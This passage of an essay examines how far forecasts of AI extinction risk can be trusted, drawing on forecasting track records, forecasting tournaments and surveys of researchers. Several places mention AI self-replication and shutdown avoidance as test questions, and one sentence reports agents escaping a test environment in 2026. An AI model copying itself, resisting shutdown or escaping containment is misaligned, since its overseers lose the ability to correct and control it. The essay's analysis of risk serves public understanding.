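Using several independent arguments for the same conclusion can also reduce the chance of error. Physicists who studied whether the Large Hadron Collider could create a dangerous black hole gave three arguments, each meant to hold if the previous one failed. Black holes that small should evaporate. If they didn't, they should still be unable to shed their electric charge, and cosmic rays would long ago have produced similar ones that got stuck in the Earth or the stars, which have survived. If that was also wrong, dangerous black holes would have destroyed white dwarf stars that astronomers can still see. If two independent arguments each have a 10% chance of being flawed, the chance that both are flawed is only 1%. Independence is hard to achieve, however, because arguments about AI often share an assumption, such as that a superintelligence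 would pursue goals at all.

### Who has to prove what

If nobody can establish the probability, policy depends on who bears the burden of proof. Narayanan and Kapoor place that burden on those who want restrictions. They give several reasons why forecasters may overestimate the risk. People who expect AI to change the world are more likely to become AI researchers, a high estimate can signal membership in AI safety circles, and people worried about extinction are drawn to forecasting as a hobby. They acknowledge that there are also reasons forecasters may underestimate the risk, but find them less persuasive. They omit these reasons, saying that only high estimates are being used to justify limits on freedom.

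The stakes explain the caution about assigning a probability to extinction. With 8.3 billion people alive, a 1% chance of extinction amounts to an expected 83 million deaths, and a 0.01% chance to 830,000. A government that multiplied probabilities by lives would act very differently in the two cases, but it can't determine from forecasters' estimates which case it is in.

Readers of the essay replied that uncertainty also counts against its own position. Narayanan and Kapoor write that restricting AI development is unnecessary and would probably increase the risk, and one reader asked how they could know that if nobody can estimate the risk. The objection succeeds against "unnecessary", which makes sense only if the risk is low or other measures would deal with it. It is weaker against the claim that restrictions would increase the risk, because one can know that removing the guard rail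 from a mountain road makes it more dangerous without knowing how dangerous it was to begin with. That claim still needs its own argument, which Narayanan and Kapoor postponed to later essays and eventually built into their account of AI as a "normal technology".

Ord and colleagues put the burden of proof on the collider's builders, asking what they would have to show before switching it on. Suppose society would accept an expected 1,000 deaths from the experiment. With 6.5 billion people alive at the time, the chance of disaster would have to be below 1.5 × 10⁻⁷. If the safety argument had a one in 10,000 chance of being flawed, which they thought generous, the chance of disaster given a flaw would have to be under 0.15%, and nobody had offered a reason to think that it was. They concluded that the safety report shouldn't settle the question, but the collider went ahead.

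Each side applies a principle that most people accept. One is that the state shouldn't restrict people without a reason they could accept, and the other is that nobody should expose others to a grave danger without showing that it is small. These principles conflict in the case of an AI company, because a ban would limit its freedom but its product might endanger everyone else. Calculating probabilities can't determine which principle should prevail. A rule about the burden of proof settles what to do while the evidence is missing, but it doesn't change the size of the risk.

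Narayanan and Kapoor advise choosing policies that suit a range of risk estimates and do some good even if the risk is negligible. The reader who raised the point about uncertainty agreed, and asked that the policies also do some good if the risk is high. If nobody knows the probability, there seems to be no reason to leave high estimates out of the range.

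## How well long-range forecasts have done

Nobody can have a record of predicting human extinction, but people have long made other predictions decades ahead, and the dates for many of those have passed. If some people reliably predicted accurately that far ahead, their views on AI would deserve more weight than a stranger's. In 2019 Luke Muehlhauser looked for evidence of such skill for his employer, Open Philanthropy, a grant-maker that bases some of its decisions on long-range forecasts. He concluded in *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?* that it is hard to learn much from past forecasting exercises.

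### Why old predictions are hard to grade

Many of the predictions Muehlhauser found were too vague to judge. In 1964, forecasters expected "reliable weather forecasts" to be in use between 1972 and 1988, but they didn't say how accurate a forecast had to be to count as reliable. Others were precise but hard to check. A 1967 forecast gave the number of Americans aged 14 and over in 2000, but the two available sources gave substantially different figures, and one counted only people aged 15 and over.

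Forecasters also rarely said how confident they were, so nobody can check their calibration. Few exercises compared forecasts with a simple rule, such as extending the previous trend, so a high score might mean only that the questions were easy. Most organisers had no plan to check the answers, which gave forecasters little reason to be careful. Even where one method beat another, the studies weren't designed to find out why. Muehlhauser wasn't sure that success on other people's questions would carry over to his employer's questions, some of which concerned events that had never happened.

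Muehlhauser also commissioned a new study, Mullins (2018), which aimed to grade at least 400 forecasts. Because it followed the design of an earlier study, he expected it to share several of these problems, but hoped to learn something from it anyway. The finished study's grading rule created a further problem by treating every forecast as a claim about when something would *first* happen. In 1975, a forecaster described the antennas that deep-space communication stations would have in 1985. The graders marked this forecast as wrong by 13 years because the stations already had those antennas in 1972. Muehlhauser advises against drawing any major conclusion from the results.

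### Nuclear weapons and borders, 25 years on

Better evidence appeared five years after his review. In *Long‐range subjective‐probability forecasts of slow‐motion variables in world politics*, Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues (2024) graded forecasts that Tetlock had collected in 1988 and 1997, some for as far as 25 years ahead. The forecasters had a fair chance because the questions concerned things that change slowly. They predicted whether a country would declare itself a nuclear power and back the claim with a test explosion, and whether a country's borders would change through war, negotiation or secession.

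Tetlock asked 13 people about nuclear weapons in 1988 and 34 people about nuclear weapons and borders in 1997. Four of the 13 and 11 of the 34 counted as specialists in nuclear proliferation, and nine of the 34 as specialists in border disputes. The others were well-educated generalists, included for comparison. Each person gave the probability of a change within 5, 10 and 25 years. The lists of countries left out obvious cases such as Iceland. By 2022, India, Pakistan and North Korea had become declared nuclear powers, and nine of the 40 border questions had ended in a change.

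Tetlock and colleagues compared the forecasters with two simple rules. The first always predicts no change. The second gives every country the frequency of change that later occurred, which nobody could have known in advance. The table shows the average Brier scores, where lower is better:

| Subject | Years ahead | "No change" rule | Frequency rule | Generalists | Specialists |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
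| Nuclear weapons | 5 | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.03 | 0.02 |
| Nuclear weapons | 10 | 0.10 | 0.09 | 0.06 | 0.03 |
| Nuclear weapons | 25 | 0.12 | 0.10 | 0.08 | 0.05 |
| Borders | 5 | 0.10 | 0.09 | 0.06 | 0.06 |
| Borders | 10 | 0.13 | 0.11 | 0.07 | 0.07 |
| Borders | 25 | 0.23 | 0.17 | 0.15 | 0.15 |

On nuclear weapons, the specialists clearly beat both the generalists and the simple rules at 10 and 25 years. In their 25-year forecasts, they gave countries that became declared nuclear powers an average probability of 72%, and those that didn't 9%. The generalists gave 52% and 13%. When the specialists put the chance above 50%, they were wrong 23% of the time, compared with 45% for the generalists, so their advantage didn't come just from giving high probabilities more often.

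On borders, specialists did no better than generalists, though both groups beat the simple rules. As forecasts looked further ahead, errors also grew about 2.5 times as fast as they did for proliferation. One explanation Tetlock and colleagues offer is that building a bomb depends on well-understood engineering, while political scientists have no equally firm principles for when countries break up. In 1997, one proliferation specialist wrote that many states could build a bomb but strong forces deterred them, that India and Pakistan were close to declaring theirs, and that North Korea was 5 to 10 years away. India and Pakistan tested weapons the following year, and North Korea did so in 2006.

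Averaging several people's forecasts also beat the typical individual, and it helped most at 25 years.

Tetlock and colleagues acknowledge several weaknesses in their study. The samples were small, and people largely classified themselves as specialists. The answers came in steps of 10 percentage points, so anyone who thought the chance was 3% had to say zero, and 65% of all the answers were zero. Forecasters spent about a minute on each country. The researchers had also chosen questions that suited forecasters, and the period was fairly calm, so a sceptic can dismiss the result as a lucky exception. Another weakness, not on their list, is that only three countries changed their nuclear status, and two of them count twice because Tetlock asked about them in both years.

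Even so, the result counts against a common belief, which Tetlock himself had encouraged, that the accuracy of expert predictions falls towards chance within about five years. Muehlhauser checked the earlier data behind that belief and found that accuracy declined less as forecasts looked further ahead than he had assumed.

### How a small yearly risk adds up

A person's forecast for 25 years has to fit their forecast for five. Suppose an event has the same probability f every year, and what happens in one year doesn't affect the next. The chance of getting through T years without it is then (1 − f)^T, so the chance that it happens at least once is:

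P = 1 − (1 − f)^T

At 1% a year, the chance over a century is 1 − 0.99^100, or 63.4%.

People both overestimate and underestimate how risk builds up over time. Adding up a yearly risk of 1% gives 100% for the century, while averaging it gives 1%. People also estimate the risk for the first few years and then raise it too little for longer periods. Under the formula for a constant risk, a 20% chance within five years becomes 36% within ten years and 67% within 25. Tetlock and colleagues found that forecasters did raise their estimates over longer periods, and that the formula matched their answers better than simple addition did. But most people who started at 10% or more gave lower estimates for longer periods than the formula does. The proliferation specialists came closest to it.

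The formula assumes that the yearly risk is constant and known. Suppose you think the risk is equally likely to be zero or 2% a year. Your average is 1% a year, but your probability of disaster over the century should be half of 1 − 0.98^100, or 43%, rather than the 63% that a known 1% risk would give. It is lower because each year without a disaster makes the safer possibility more likely. The risk from AI may not be constant either. If most of the danger comes when superintelligence first appears, a constant rate will be too low for those years and too high for the rest.

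### Grading the futurists

Predictions about technology are closer to the subject of AI than predictions about borders. Holden Karnofsky's *The Track Record of Futurists Seems ... Fine* examines whether such predictions are as hopeless as people often assume. Karnofsky asked Arb Research to grade the predictions in the nonfiction of Isaac Asimov, Arthur C. Clarke and Robert Heinlein, who became famous for their stories rather than for the accuracy of their predictions.

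Arb's researchers collected 475 files, about a third of the nonfiction by Asimov, Clarke and Heinlein, and graded the predictions in them. Karnofsky looked at the predictions for at least 30 years ahead and set aside the ambiguous ones. Among the rest, 44% of Asimov's came true, 47% of Clarke's and 32% of Heinlein's. In 1964, Asimov correctly predicted that only unmanned ships would have landed on Mars by 2014, but he wrongly expected ground vehicles to travel a foot or two above the road. Asimov and Clarke did slightly better on the predictions the graders considered difficult than on the whole set, while Heinlein got one of 17 right.

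A blogger who used to work at Google judged the people on Wikipedia's list of well-known futurists much more harshly. Of those whose predictions were clear enough to score, none got more than about 10% right. The inventor Ray Kurzweil appears in both assessments, and his scores vary widely. One admirer said 86% of his predictions were right, but the blogger checked the list behind that claim and got 7%. Karnofsky cites two other reviews of predictions that Kurzweil made in 1999. In the first, about half of his predictions for 2009 were at least weakly true. In the second, false predictions for 2019 outnumbered true ones by almost three to one.

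Much of the disagreement comes from how strictly people grade. Karnofsky counts "weakly true" predictions as successes, while the blogger considers a partly true prediction false as written. This affects even a good forecaster's score. The blogger gave the programmer Steve Yegge 4.5 out of nine for a set of predictions from 2004 when grading them as written, but seven or eight when giving credit for being broadly right. The graders also chose different people, and some predictions are much easier than others. Karnofsky mentions two further studies, one about military technology, that found accuracy rates of 76% and 37%, but says he can't interpret those numbers without knowing how difficult the predictions were.

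Karnofsky expects today's AI forecasters to do better than the three novelists because they weigh arguments, survey experts and practise calibration. That is plausible, but effort hasn't always helped much. *The Year 2000*, by the professionals Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener, was among the most respected works of its kind. About 45% of its forecasts proved accurate, which is close to the rate for Asimov and Clarke. Muehlhauser reads the book as claiming 90 to 95% confidence. If he is right, its Brier score would be between 0.45 and 0.50, about twice as bad as answering 50% to everything. Karnofsky replies that an overconfident forecaster can still have something useful to say. But people asking about extinction mostly want to know the probability, and a forecaster who claims 95% certainty while being right half the time gets probabilities wrong.

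Forecasters who give probabilities also tend to expect too much change. On PredictionBook, a website where hobbyists record their forecasts, events happened less often than users expected, and the gap was wider for forecasts made years ahead. Yet forecasts made more than five years ahead had a better average Brier score than those made less than a year ahead, 0.140 against 0.162. The most likely explanation is that the long-range questions were easier, so the scores aren't evidence that people forecast better over longer periods.

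Some kinds of prediction also seem harder than others. *Futurism's Track Record* looks at many old technology predictions and reports the impression, without a count, that futurists are fairly good at judging what will become technically possible. They are often too optimistic about when, and they show little ability to predict the long-term social consequences. If people build superintelligence, whether humans survive would be one of those consequences, so a forecaster could be right that it will be built and still have no idea what would follow.

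### AI timelines and the reach of a trend

People have been predicting the arrival of human-level AI since the 1950s. Stuart Armstrong and Kaj Sotala examined 95 of these predictions in *How We're Predicting AI* (2012). More than a third put the arrival 15 to 25 years after the prediction was made. Experts' dates looked much like those of non-experts and those of earlier predictions that had already failed. This is a good reason to distrust dates based on intuition about the field. It is weaker evidence against forecasts based on measured progress, because forecasters had few measurements to use in the period studied.

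The AI Futures Project made more testable predictions in *AI 2027*, a detailed scenario it published in April 2025. In early 2026 the group graded its predictions for 2025. It estimated that progress on the measures it could quantify had run at roughly two-thirds of the predicted pace, and that most of its other predictions were on schedule. The group was grading its own work, and over less than a year, but few earlier forecasters wrote anything precise enough to grade so soon. At two-thirds of the predicted pace, a development expected in three years would take four and a half, and the delay would be greater for longer forecasts.

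Exponential trends spread much faster than that. METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, measures progress by the length of task that a model can complete half the time, where length means how long a skilled person would need. It has published a doubling time of 89 days for the period since 2024 and one of 207 days for a longer period. If a quantity doubles every d days, it grows by a factor of 2^(t/d) in t days. The two rates give these results:

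| Time ahead | Growth at 89 days | Growth at 207 days | Ratio between them |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | about 17 times | about 3.4 times | about 5 |
| 3 years | about 5,000 times | about 40 times | about 130 |
| 10 years | about 2 trillion times | about 200,000 times | about 11 million |

Starting from tasks that take a person an hour, after three years the slower trend reaches tasks that take about a week of full-time work, and the faster one reaches tasks that take about two and a half years. Both rates come from measurements, and choosing between them resembles choosing a reference class. The longer period contains more data, but the recent one may be a better guide to how companies develop AI now. Over ten years, the two results differ so much that we can conclude almost nothing from the calculation except that the tasks would become much longer if the trend lasts.

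Past data alone aren't enough to tell whether a trend will last. In 2001 Kurzweil wrote that people were gaining almost half a year of life expectancy every year, and that within ten years they would be gaining more than a year annually. In the United States the actual gain at the time was about 0.2 years per year, and it didn't accelerate as he expected.

*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026) is a RAND report that language models mostly drafted and people checked. It concludes that too few AI forecasts have resolved so far to test anyone's calibration. It also argues that some inputs, such as trends in computing power, are informative about the near future. For the longer term, it advises governments to prepare for several plausible scenarios instead of relying on a single date.

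### Forecasts of nuclear war

In 1997 Tetlock also asked his 34 forecasters how likely it was that someone would use a nuclear weapon in combat. Among the forecasts in his study, these come closest to a question about survival, since they concern a catastrophe that hadn't happened in the preceding half-century. The average answers were:

| Years ahead | Proliferation specialists | Generalists |
|---|---|---|
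| 10 | 5% | 13% |
| 25 | 11% | 18% |
| 50 | 29% | 30% |
| 100 | 40% | 42% |

No nuclear war had occurred by 2022, so the specialists scored better than the generalists for the first two periods. Tetlock and colleagues calculated that if one had broken out before 2007, the specialists' average Brier score would have been 0.85, worse than the generalists' 0.73. The absence of war also doesn't show that the specialists' numbers were right. Even if the true risk had been 5% a year, there would have been a 28% chance of 25 years without a nuclear war.

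The specialists and generalists gave almost the same 50-year and 100-year forecasts, so knowing which group was more skilled doesn't help to narrow the estimate. The forecasters' views on nuclear deterrence mattered much more. Those who thought it was fragile gave far higher probabilities of war than those who thought it was robust, and the correlation was strongest for the 100-year forecasts, at 0.77. The long-range forecasts were largely based on a theory about how the world works, which 25 years of peace could only partly test.

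Estimates of extinction by AI probably depend on theory in the same way, for example on whether a forecaster thinks people could correct a superintelligence with the wrong goals. The proliferation specialists could draw on several decades of experience with countries that had built bombs, or had tried and given up, but nobody has comparable experience with superintelligence. People who know present AI systems well may still be better at forecasting what those systems will be able to do in a few years, and the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament has begun to produce resolved questions that bear on this. But this would support their estimates of extinction only if they could also explain how those abilities would lead to it and had separate evidence for that explanation.

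## What experts and forecasters estimate, and how far the estimates can be checked

The Forecasting Research Institute, whose researchers include Tetlock, set up the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament partly to learn whether people who forecast well over a few years hold a particular view of the dangers of the next century. The tournament ran from June to October 2022 with 169 participants. About half were superforecasters, people with a record of accurate forecasts, mostly on questions that resolve within about a year. The others were experts on AI, nuclear weapons, pandemics or threats to humanity in general.

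Over the tournament's four stages, participants made their own forecasts, wrote out their reasons, and revised both in discussion with a team. The institute offered prizes for persuasive arguments because it wanted to see whether people with opposing views could change one another's minds.

One question asked for the probability that AI would cause human extinction or reduce the world's population below 5,000. The median answers were:

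| Group | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI experts | 0.02% | 1.1% | 3% |
| Superforecasters | 0.0001% | 0.03% | 0.38% |

The AI experts' median estimate is about eight times the superforecasters' for 2100 and 200 times theirs for 2030. Estimates also varied widely within each group. For 2100, the highest superforecaster estimate was about 100 billion times the lowest nonzero one. Only about 30 participants were AI experts, so replacing a few of them could have noticeably changed their median.

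The low threshold for extinction, fewer than 5,000 people left alive, accounts for some of the superforecasters' confidence. Several teams argued that to reach it, an AI would have to hunt people down in the most remote places. Two million people live in the Sahara, and perhaps ten thousand belong to tribes that avoid the outside world. The superforecasters gave a 2.13% chance that AI would cause a global catastrophe by 2100, meaning the death of more than 10% of humanity. That is over five times their estimate for extinction, while the experts' estimate for catastrophe was only about four times their own estimate for extinction.

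According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*, few participants on either side changed their minds, even among the most active and despite financial incentives. People who thought AI was very dangerous also tended to give high probabilities for nuclear war and engineered diseases. This suggests their answers partly reflected a general sense of how fragile the world is, as well as what they knew about AI.

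Some participants blamed the format. They debated in written comment threads with teammates they knew mostly by username, and one recalled waiting more than a week for replies and forgetting the subject in the meantime. About half of the experts dropped out, compared with a fifth of the superforecasters. A better-run debate might have changed people's views more, and the institute later tried one.

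### Rewarding people for predicting one another

Participants can't wait until 2100 to be rewarded for accuracy, so the institute used reciprocal scoring for questions that resolve after 2030. Participants gave their own forecasts and predicted what the other experts and superforecasters would say. Those whose predictions came closest to the others' actual forecasts got the highest scores. The method makes sense if careful people's forecasts tend towards the truth, because working out the truth is then a good way to predict what they will say.

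But a person can also score well just by knowing what other people think. Suppose you believe the risk is 20% and expect the median superforecaster to say 0.4%. You score best by predicting 0.4%, whether or not the superforecasters are right.

Participants who were good at predicting the other participants' views gave lower probabilities of extinction and catastrophe from every source, which could be a reason to trust the low numbers. However, the superforecasters outscored the experts only because they were better at predicting fellow superforecasters, and both groups predicted the experts about equally well. Superforecasters are a small community whose members have spent a lot of time discussing forecasts with one another, so they may have already known their colleagues' opinions. This explains less well why the better predictors within each group also gave lower probabilities. To find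 out whether these people were better forecasters or just better judges of opinion, the institute needed to compare their forecasts with events.

### The first 38 answers

By 2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had been settled by events. In *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, the institute reports that participants had badly underestimated AI progress. The table gives the probability each group had assigned to the level that AI systems went on to reach:

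| Test | AI experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| MATH, competition mathematics | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| MMLU, exam questions in many subjects | 25% | 7.2% |
| QuALITY, questions about long texts | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, reached in July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |

The experts were less surprised than the superforecasters, but how strongly this supports their view of AI progress depends on how the four results are related. If the results were independent, we could multiply the ratios between the two columns, which would favour the experts' view by about 65 to 1. If all four came from a single surprise, the rapid improvement of language models, the ratio would be only about 2.5 to 1. The lower figure is probably closer to the truth, since the same few models tend to do well on all such tests.

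Participants overestimated progress in green technology, so they didn't underestimate new technology in general. In 2024, machines captured 0.01 million tonnes of carbon dioxide directly from the air, while the superforecasters' median forecast had been 0.32 million and the experts' 0.60 million.

Across all 38 questions, superforecasters and experts answering questions in their own fields were almost equally accurate, and both did far better than a sample of the educated public. But individual forecasters failed to beat two simple rules: predicting no change and extending the current trend. The median of everyone's forecasts was considerably more accurate than a typical individual's forecasts. It may have slightly beaten the no-change rule, but it didn't beat the trend rule. The questions suited these rules because many concerned rare events that didn't happen or quantities that change slowly.

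The Forecasting Research Institute also compared accuracy on these questions with views on long-term risk, and every correlation was close to zero. Short-term accuracy is therefore no reason to prefer the high or the low estimates of extinction risk. The result also weakens the argument from reciprocal scoring, because people who were good at predicting opinions gave lower risk estimates, but those who were good at predicting events did not.

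Thirty-eight questions are too few to rule out a weak connection, and only some of them concerned AI. More will resolve in 2030, including whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will have affirmed by then that artificial general intelligence (AGI) exists. The superforecasters gave that a 1% chance and the experts 9%.

Someone who underestimated AI progress should presumably raise their estimate of the risk, and a survey after the tournament suggests by how much. In it, some of the participants gave estimates on the assumption that AGI would exist by 2070. The superforecasters' median for extinction by 2100 rose from 0.225% to 1%, and the AI experts' rose from 2% to 6%. The experts' median was still six times the superforecasters', down from about nine times, so their disagreement about when AGI will arrive explains only a small part of the gap. The comparison is imperfect because the new question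 did not specify AI as the cause of extinction.

### The search for a decisive question

In April and May 2023, the Forecasting Research Institute tried again with fewer people and much more time. Its report, *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, describes an adversarial collaboration, in which opponents work together to find out why they disagree. Eleven participants were worried about AI and eleven were sceptical. The worried participants were experts recommended by staff at Open Philanthropy, which funded the project, and by others in the effective altruism movement. Nine of the sceptics were superforecasters.

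Over eight weeks, the median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project and the median worried participant spent 31. They read, argued online and held video calls, and by the end each side could summarise the other's arguments well. Yet the worried group's median probability of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 fell only from 25% to 20%, while the sceptics' rose from 0.10% to 0.12%. Many participants said they had changed their estimates for reasons other than the project's arguments. Misunderstanding and lack of effort therefore don't explain the disagreement well.

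The sceptics gave a 90% chance, and the worried group 88%, that by 2100 AI would outperform humans in more than 95% of economically relevant kinds of mental work. If nearly all the risk comes from such AI, dividing each group's overall risk estimate by this probability gives roughly the risk it expected if such AI arrived, which is about 0.13% for the sceptics and 23% for the worried group. Their disagreement was therefore almost entirely about what would happen after such AI arrived.

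The participants then looked for cruxes, questions that would resolve by 2030 and whose answers would change people's minds as much as possible. One of the best was whether METR or a similar group would find that AI had developed dangerous abilities such as copying itself without help and avoiding shutdown. The institute calculated that the answer should, on average, narrow the 22.7-percentage-point gap between a typical worried participant and a typical sceptic by 1.2 points, or about 5%.

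A much larger effect is unlikely, because a consistent person can revise an estimate only so far. A sceptic who puts a catastrophe at 0.12% and gives the METR finding a 10% chance can't go above 1.2% if METR does find such abilities. Suppose a worried person at 20% gives the finding a 50% chance, and would go up to 25% if it came and down to 15% if it didn't. The gap between them, now about 20 points, would shrink to about 15 if METR didn't find the abilities but widen to about 24 if it did, even though both people had taken the evidence seriously. To move much closer to the worried side, the sceptic would have to see something they had considered nearly impossible.

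The most informative questions for the worried group were about research on aligning AI with human intentions, while those for the sceptics were about lethal technologies and AI systems that harm people in pursuit of power. Questions about economic effects and most advances in AI's abilities, which dominate public debate, were not very informative. One of the most informative questions for both groups was whether their own peers would change their minds.

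The sceptics mostly distrusted long theoretical arguments but said that demonstrations of dangerous behaviour would shift their views. The escape of OpenAI's agents from their test environment in July 2026 is roughly that kind of evidence, though escaping a test is easier than surviving on the internet while people try to shut the agents down. The two groups also relied on different historical precedents. Sceptics expected the world to change slowly, as it usually has, while the worried group thought of the large mammals that died out on most continents after humans arrived. Eight weeks of discussion didn't resolve this reference-class problem.

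The two groups' forecasts were closer over a thousand years. The worried group gave a 40% chance, and the sceptics 30%, that AI would cause extinction, a major fall in population or very low self-reported well-being in that time. This question changed both the time limit and the outcome, so it is hard to know which change narrowed the gap more. If the yearly risk were constant, a 30% chance over a thousand years would imply about 2.7% by 2100, more than 20 times the chance the sceptics gave of an existential catastrophe by then. Either they expected most of the harm to fall short of an existential catastrophe, or they expected it to come late. The sceptics' median date for AI replacing humans as the main force shaping the future was 2450, compared with 2045 for the worried group, which gives some support to the second explanation.

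The institute has a related project on conditional trees. To build one, AI experts estimate how likely an early event is, then how likely later events are if it does or doesn't happen, and so on until the branches reach the final outcome. The aim is to find the early events that would be most informative about the risk. A tree shows forecasters what they have committed themselves to thinking in 2030 if a particular event happens by then, but it can't make their probabilities accurate.

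### The expert panel of 2026

The institute now regularly surveys AI experts, superforecasters and members of the public in its Longitudinal Expert AI Panel. In *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, it reports answers from 19 May to 10 June 2026 about a global catastrophe caused directly by AI. The experts' median probabilities depended on how fast AI progresses until 2030:

| Progress until 2030 | Catastrophe by 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
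|---|---|---|---|
| Slow: AI is a capable assistant | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
| Rapid: AI matches or surpasses the best humans at mental and physical tasks | 1% | 5% | 10% |

These are conditional forecasts of a catastrophe that most people would survive, so the 10% is not comparable with Hubinger's figure for extinction within a decade. The overall probability also depends on how likely rapid progress is. If rapid progress has a 10% chance and all other progress is treated as slow, these forecasts imply a 2.8% chance of a catastrophe by 2100. If rapid progress has a 50% chance, they imply 6%.

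In an earlier survey, the panel's experts gave a figure of 23% for rapid progress. This was their prediction of what share of the panel would say in 2030 that the world most resembled the rapid scenario, not the probability of that scenario. An expert who was certain that 23% of the panel would choose it would answer 23%, even if they saw no chance of rapid progress. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Introducing LEAP* now carries a correction on this point, made after criticism in which titotal played an important part.

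In the rapid scenario, the experts put the chance of a catastrophe from any cause by 2100 at 15%, and the median expert attributed about two-thirds of the total risk to AI. With slow progress, AI's share was about 30%. Many thought rapid progress was more dangerous because society would have less time to adapt. The experts disagreed about whether smaller disasters would lead governments to act before one killed hundreds of millions of people.

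People can check some of the panel's forecasts much sooner. The median expert gave a 62% chance, and the median superforecaster 70%, that by 2050 a single AI-driven event will kill at least 50 people or cause $100 billion in damage. Both groups thought that such an event, if it happens, is as likely as not to come by 2035. The institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* reports forecasts of the longest software task that an AI model will complete 80% of the time by the end of 2026. The experts said 3.4 hours and the superforecasters 3.5, up from 1.5 hours when the survey began in April.

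The superforecasters' median date for eight-hour tasks was 2028, and the experts' was 2030. In 2022 the superforecasters were the more doubtful group about AI. They may have learned from their mistake, or the new panel may contain different kinds of people. Either way, a forecaster can now expect rapid progress without expecting extinction, and we can't judge from good scores on these questions whether that combination is right.

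### The surveys of AI researchers

AI Impacts, a research project led by Katja Grace, has surveyed a much larger group four times since 2016. Its latest results, *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*, appeared in September 2026, the same month as Hubinger's and Hinton's statements. But the researchers answered the survey in December 2024, so their answers don't reflect the events of 2025 and 2026.

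The main question was how likely future AI advances were to cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". According to Portfolio, a Hungarian news site, the median answer was 10%, up from 5% in 2023, and the mean was 18.3%. The question covers both extinction and disempowerment and has no time limit, so a researcher who answered 10% might put the chance of extinction this century at well under 1%.

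The doubling of the median exaggerates the change in opinion. The mean rose by only about an eighth from 16.2% in 2023. People tend to give round numbers, and when many answer either 5% or 10%, a small shift in opinion can move the median from one to the other. Across three versions of the question, only 51% of researchers in the new survey gave at least 10%.

Researchers also disagreed widely. Hanania, in *Which Experts Should You Trust on AI Doom?*, interprets the results as showing that a quarter of them gave estimates of 1% or less and another quarter gave 25% or more. He points out that outsiders can usually trust an expert consensus, but there isn't one here.

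AI Impacts wrote to 19,874 addresses of people who had published at six leading AI venues, and about 10% replied. If 51% of respondents gave an estimate of at least 10%, they make up only about 5% of everyone invited. The share among everyone invited could in principle be anything from 5% to 95%, depending on the views of those who did not reply, and only evidence about them can narrow that range.

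AI Impacts' *FAQ*, which defends the 2023 survey, gives three reasons to doubt that worried people were more likely to respond. The invitation gave the topic as the future of AI progress and didn't mention risk, so worried people had no obvious reason to reply more often. About 95% of those who answered any question reached the end, which means few people quit over the questions about extinction. Most usefully, respondents who said they had thought little or very little about the effects of smarter-than-human machines gave the same median, 5%, as everyone else, so AI safety campaigners can't have produced that result by filling in the survey in large numbers.

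This is a good answer to the charge that activists distorted the survey. But if people who have barely considered the subject give the same number as people who have studied it, the number may not reflect much expertise. AI Impacts calls the answers rough estimates and sees little reason to think them highly reliable. It argues that they are still informative, because people used to say that nobody who worked in AI was worried, and the answers show that this is clearly false.

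The 2024 survey also probably included too few people from the leading AI companies, whose views may well differ, because these companies have been publishing less at the venues that AI Impacts used. Palisade Research, a non-profit that studies AI risk, has filmed interviews with 22 current and former employees of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, and has released 12 of them. In one, Geoffrey Irving, who worked at OpenAI and Google DeepMind, puts the chance of extinction at about a half. But the interviewers themselves say that the sample isn't representative, as the Czech technology site SMARTmania notes. They found people through their own contacts, and those with something to say were more likely to agree to be interviewed.

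### Who answers, and what the question says

In February 2026, organisers of the Summit on Existential Security surveyed people who were about to attend, most of them leaders in AI safety and related fields. Among the 59 who allowed their answers to be published, the median estimate was a 25% chance of extinction or permanent disempowerment before 2100. That is two and a half times the AI researchers' median, even though the researchers' question had no time limit. People who think AI might kill everyone are more likely to make preventing it their career, so we should expect a high number from this group whether the risk is large or small. They have also thought about the problem longer than most people, and we can't tell from the survey how much their estimates reflect what they learned and how much they reflect who chooses to work on it.

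An audience at Harvard gave even higher numbers. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) used an adapted version of AI Impacts' question. Before the event, the median answer was in the 40–60% range, and the mean was 50.5%. The respondents had chosen to attend an event about AI risk, which probably explains much of the difference. They also picked from ranges instead of writing a number, and the question had an added remark with the word "unimpeded". If they took that to mean nobody would try to slow AI down, they were giving a conditional forecast, which one would expect to be higher.

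The estimates in this table differ by a factor of more than a hundred, but no two rows except the first pair put the same question to different people:

| Who answered | What they gave a probability for | Median |
|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters, 2022 | AI reduces humanity below 5,000 by 2100 | 0.38% |
| AI experts, 2022 | the same | 3% |
| AI researchers, December 2024 | extinction or similar disempowerment, no date | 10% |
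| Safety leaders, February 2026 | extinction or permanent disempowerment by 2100 | 25% |
| Harvard audience | extinction or severe disempowerment, "unimpeded" | 40–60% |

The way a question is asked can change the answer enormously. During the tournament, the Forecasting Research Institute asked members of the public for the chance of human extinction by 2100. The median was 5% when they answered in percentages, but about a million times lower when they answered in odds, such as "1 in 1,000", and saw examples of very unlikely events. Commenters on the institute's announcement debate whether the odds or the examples caused the difference. One suggestion is that people associate percentages with elections and odds with lotteries, so someone who only means "very unlikely" writes 1% in one case and one in a million in the other.

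An employee of the institute expected the effect to be smaller for experts, who already had opinions, and for superforecasters, who are used to probabilities. That is plausible, but an effect only a thousandth as large would still multiply an estimate by a thousand. Participants had also seen seven earlier estimates in their background material. Four were exactly 5%, which may have drawn some experts towards similar numbers.

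AI researchers' answers to questions about automation are sensitive to wording. In the 2024 survey, researchers asked when machines would do every task better and more cheaply than humans gave a median date of 2042, while those asked when every occupation could be automated gave 2098. A machine that can do every task can presumably do every job, so the dates should be close. Sarma and colleagues note that the gap was even larger in 2023, at 69 years. The answers on extinction varied less. According to *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024), the share of researchers who gave it at least a 10% chance ranged from 38% to 51%, depending on the version of the question.

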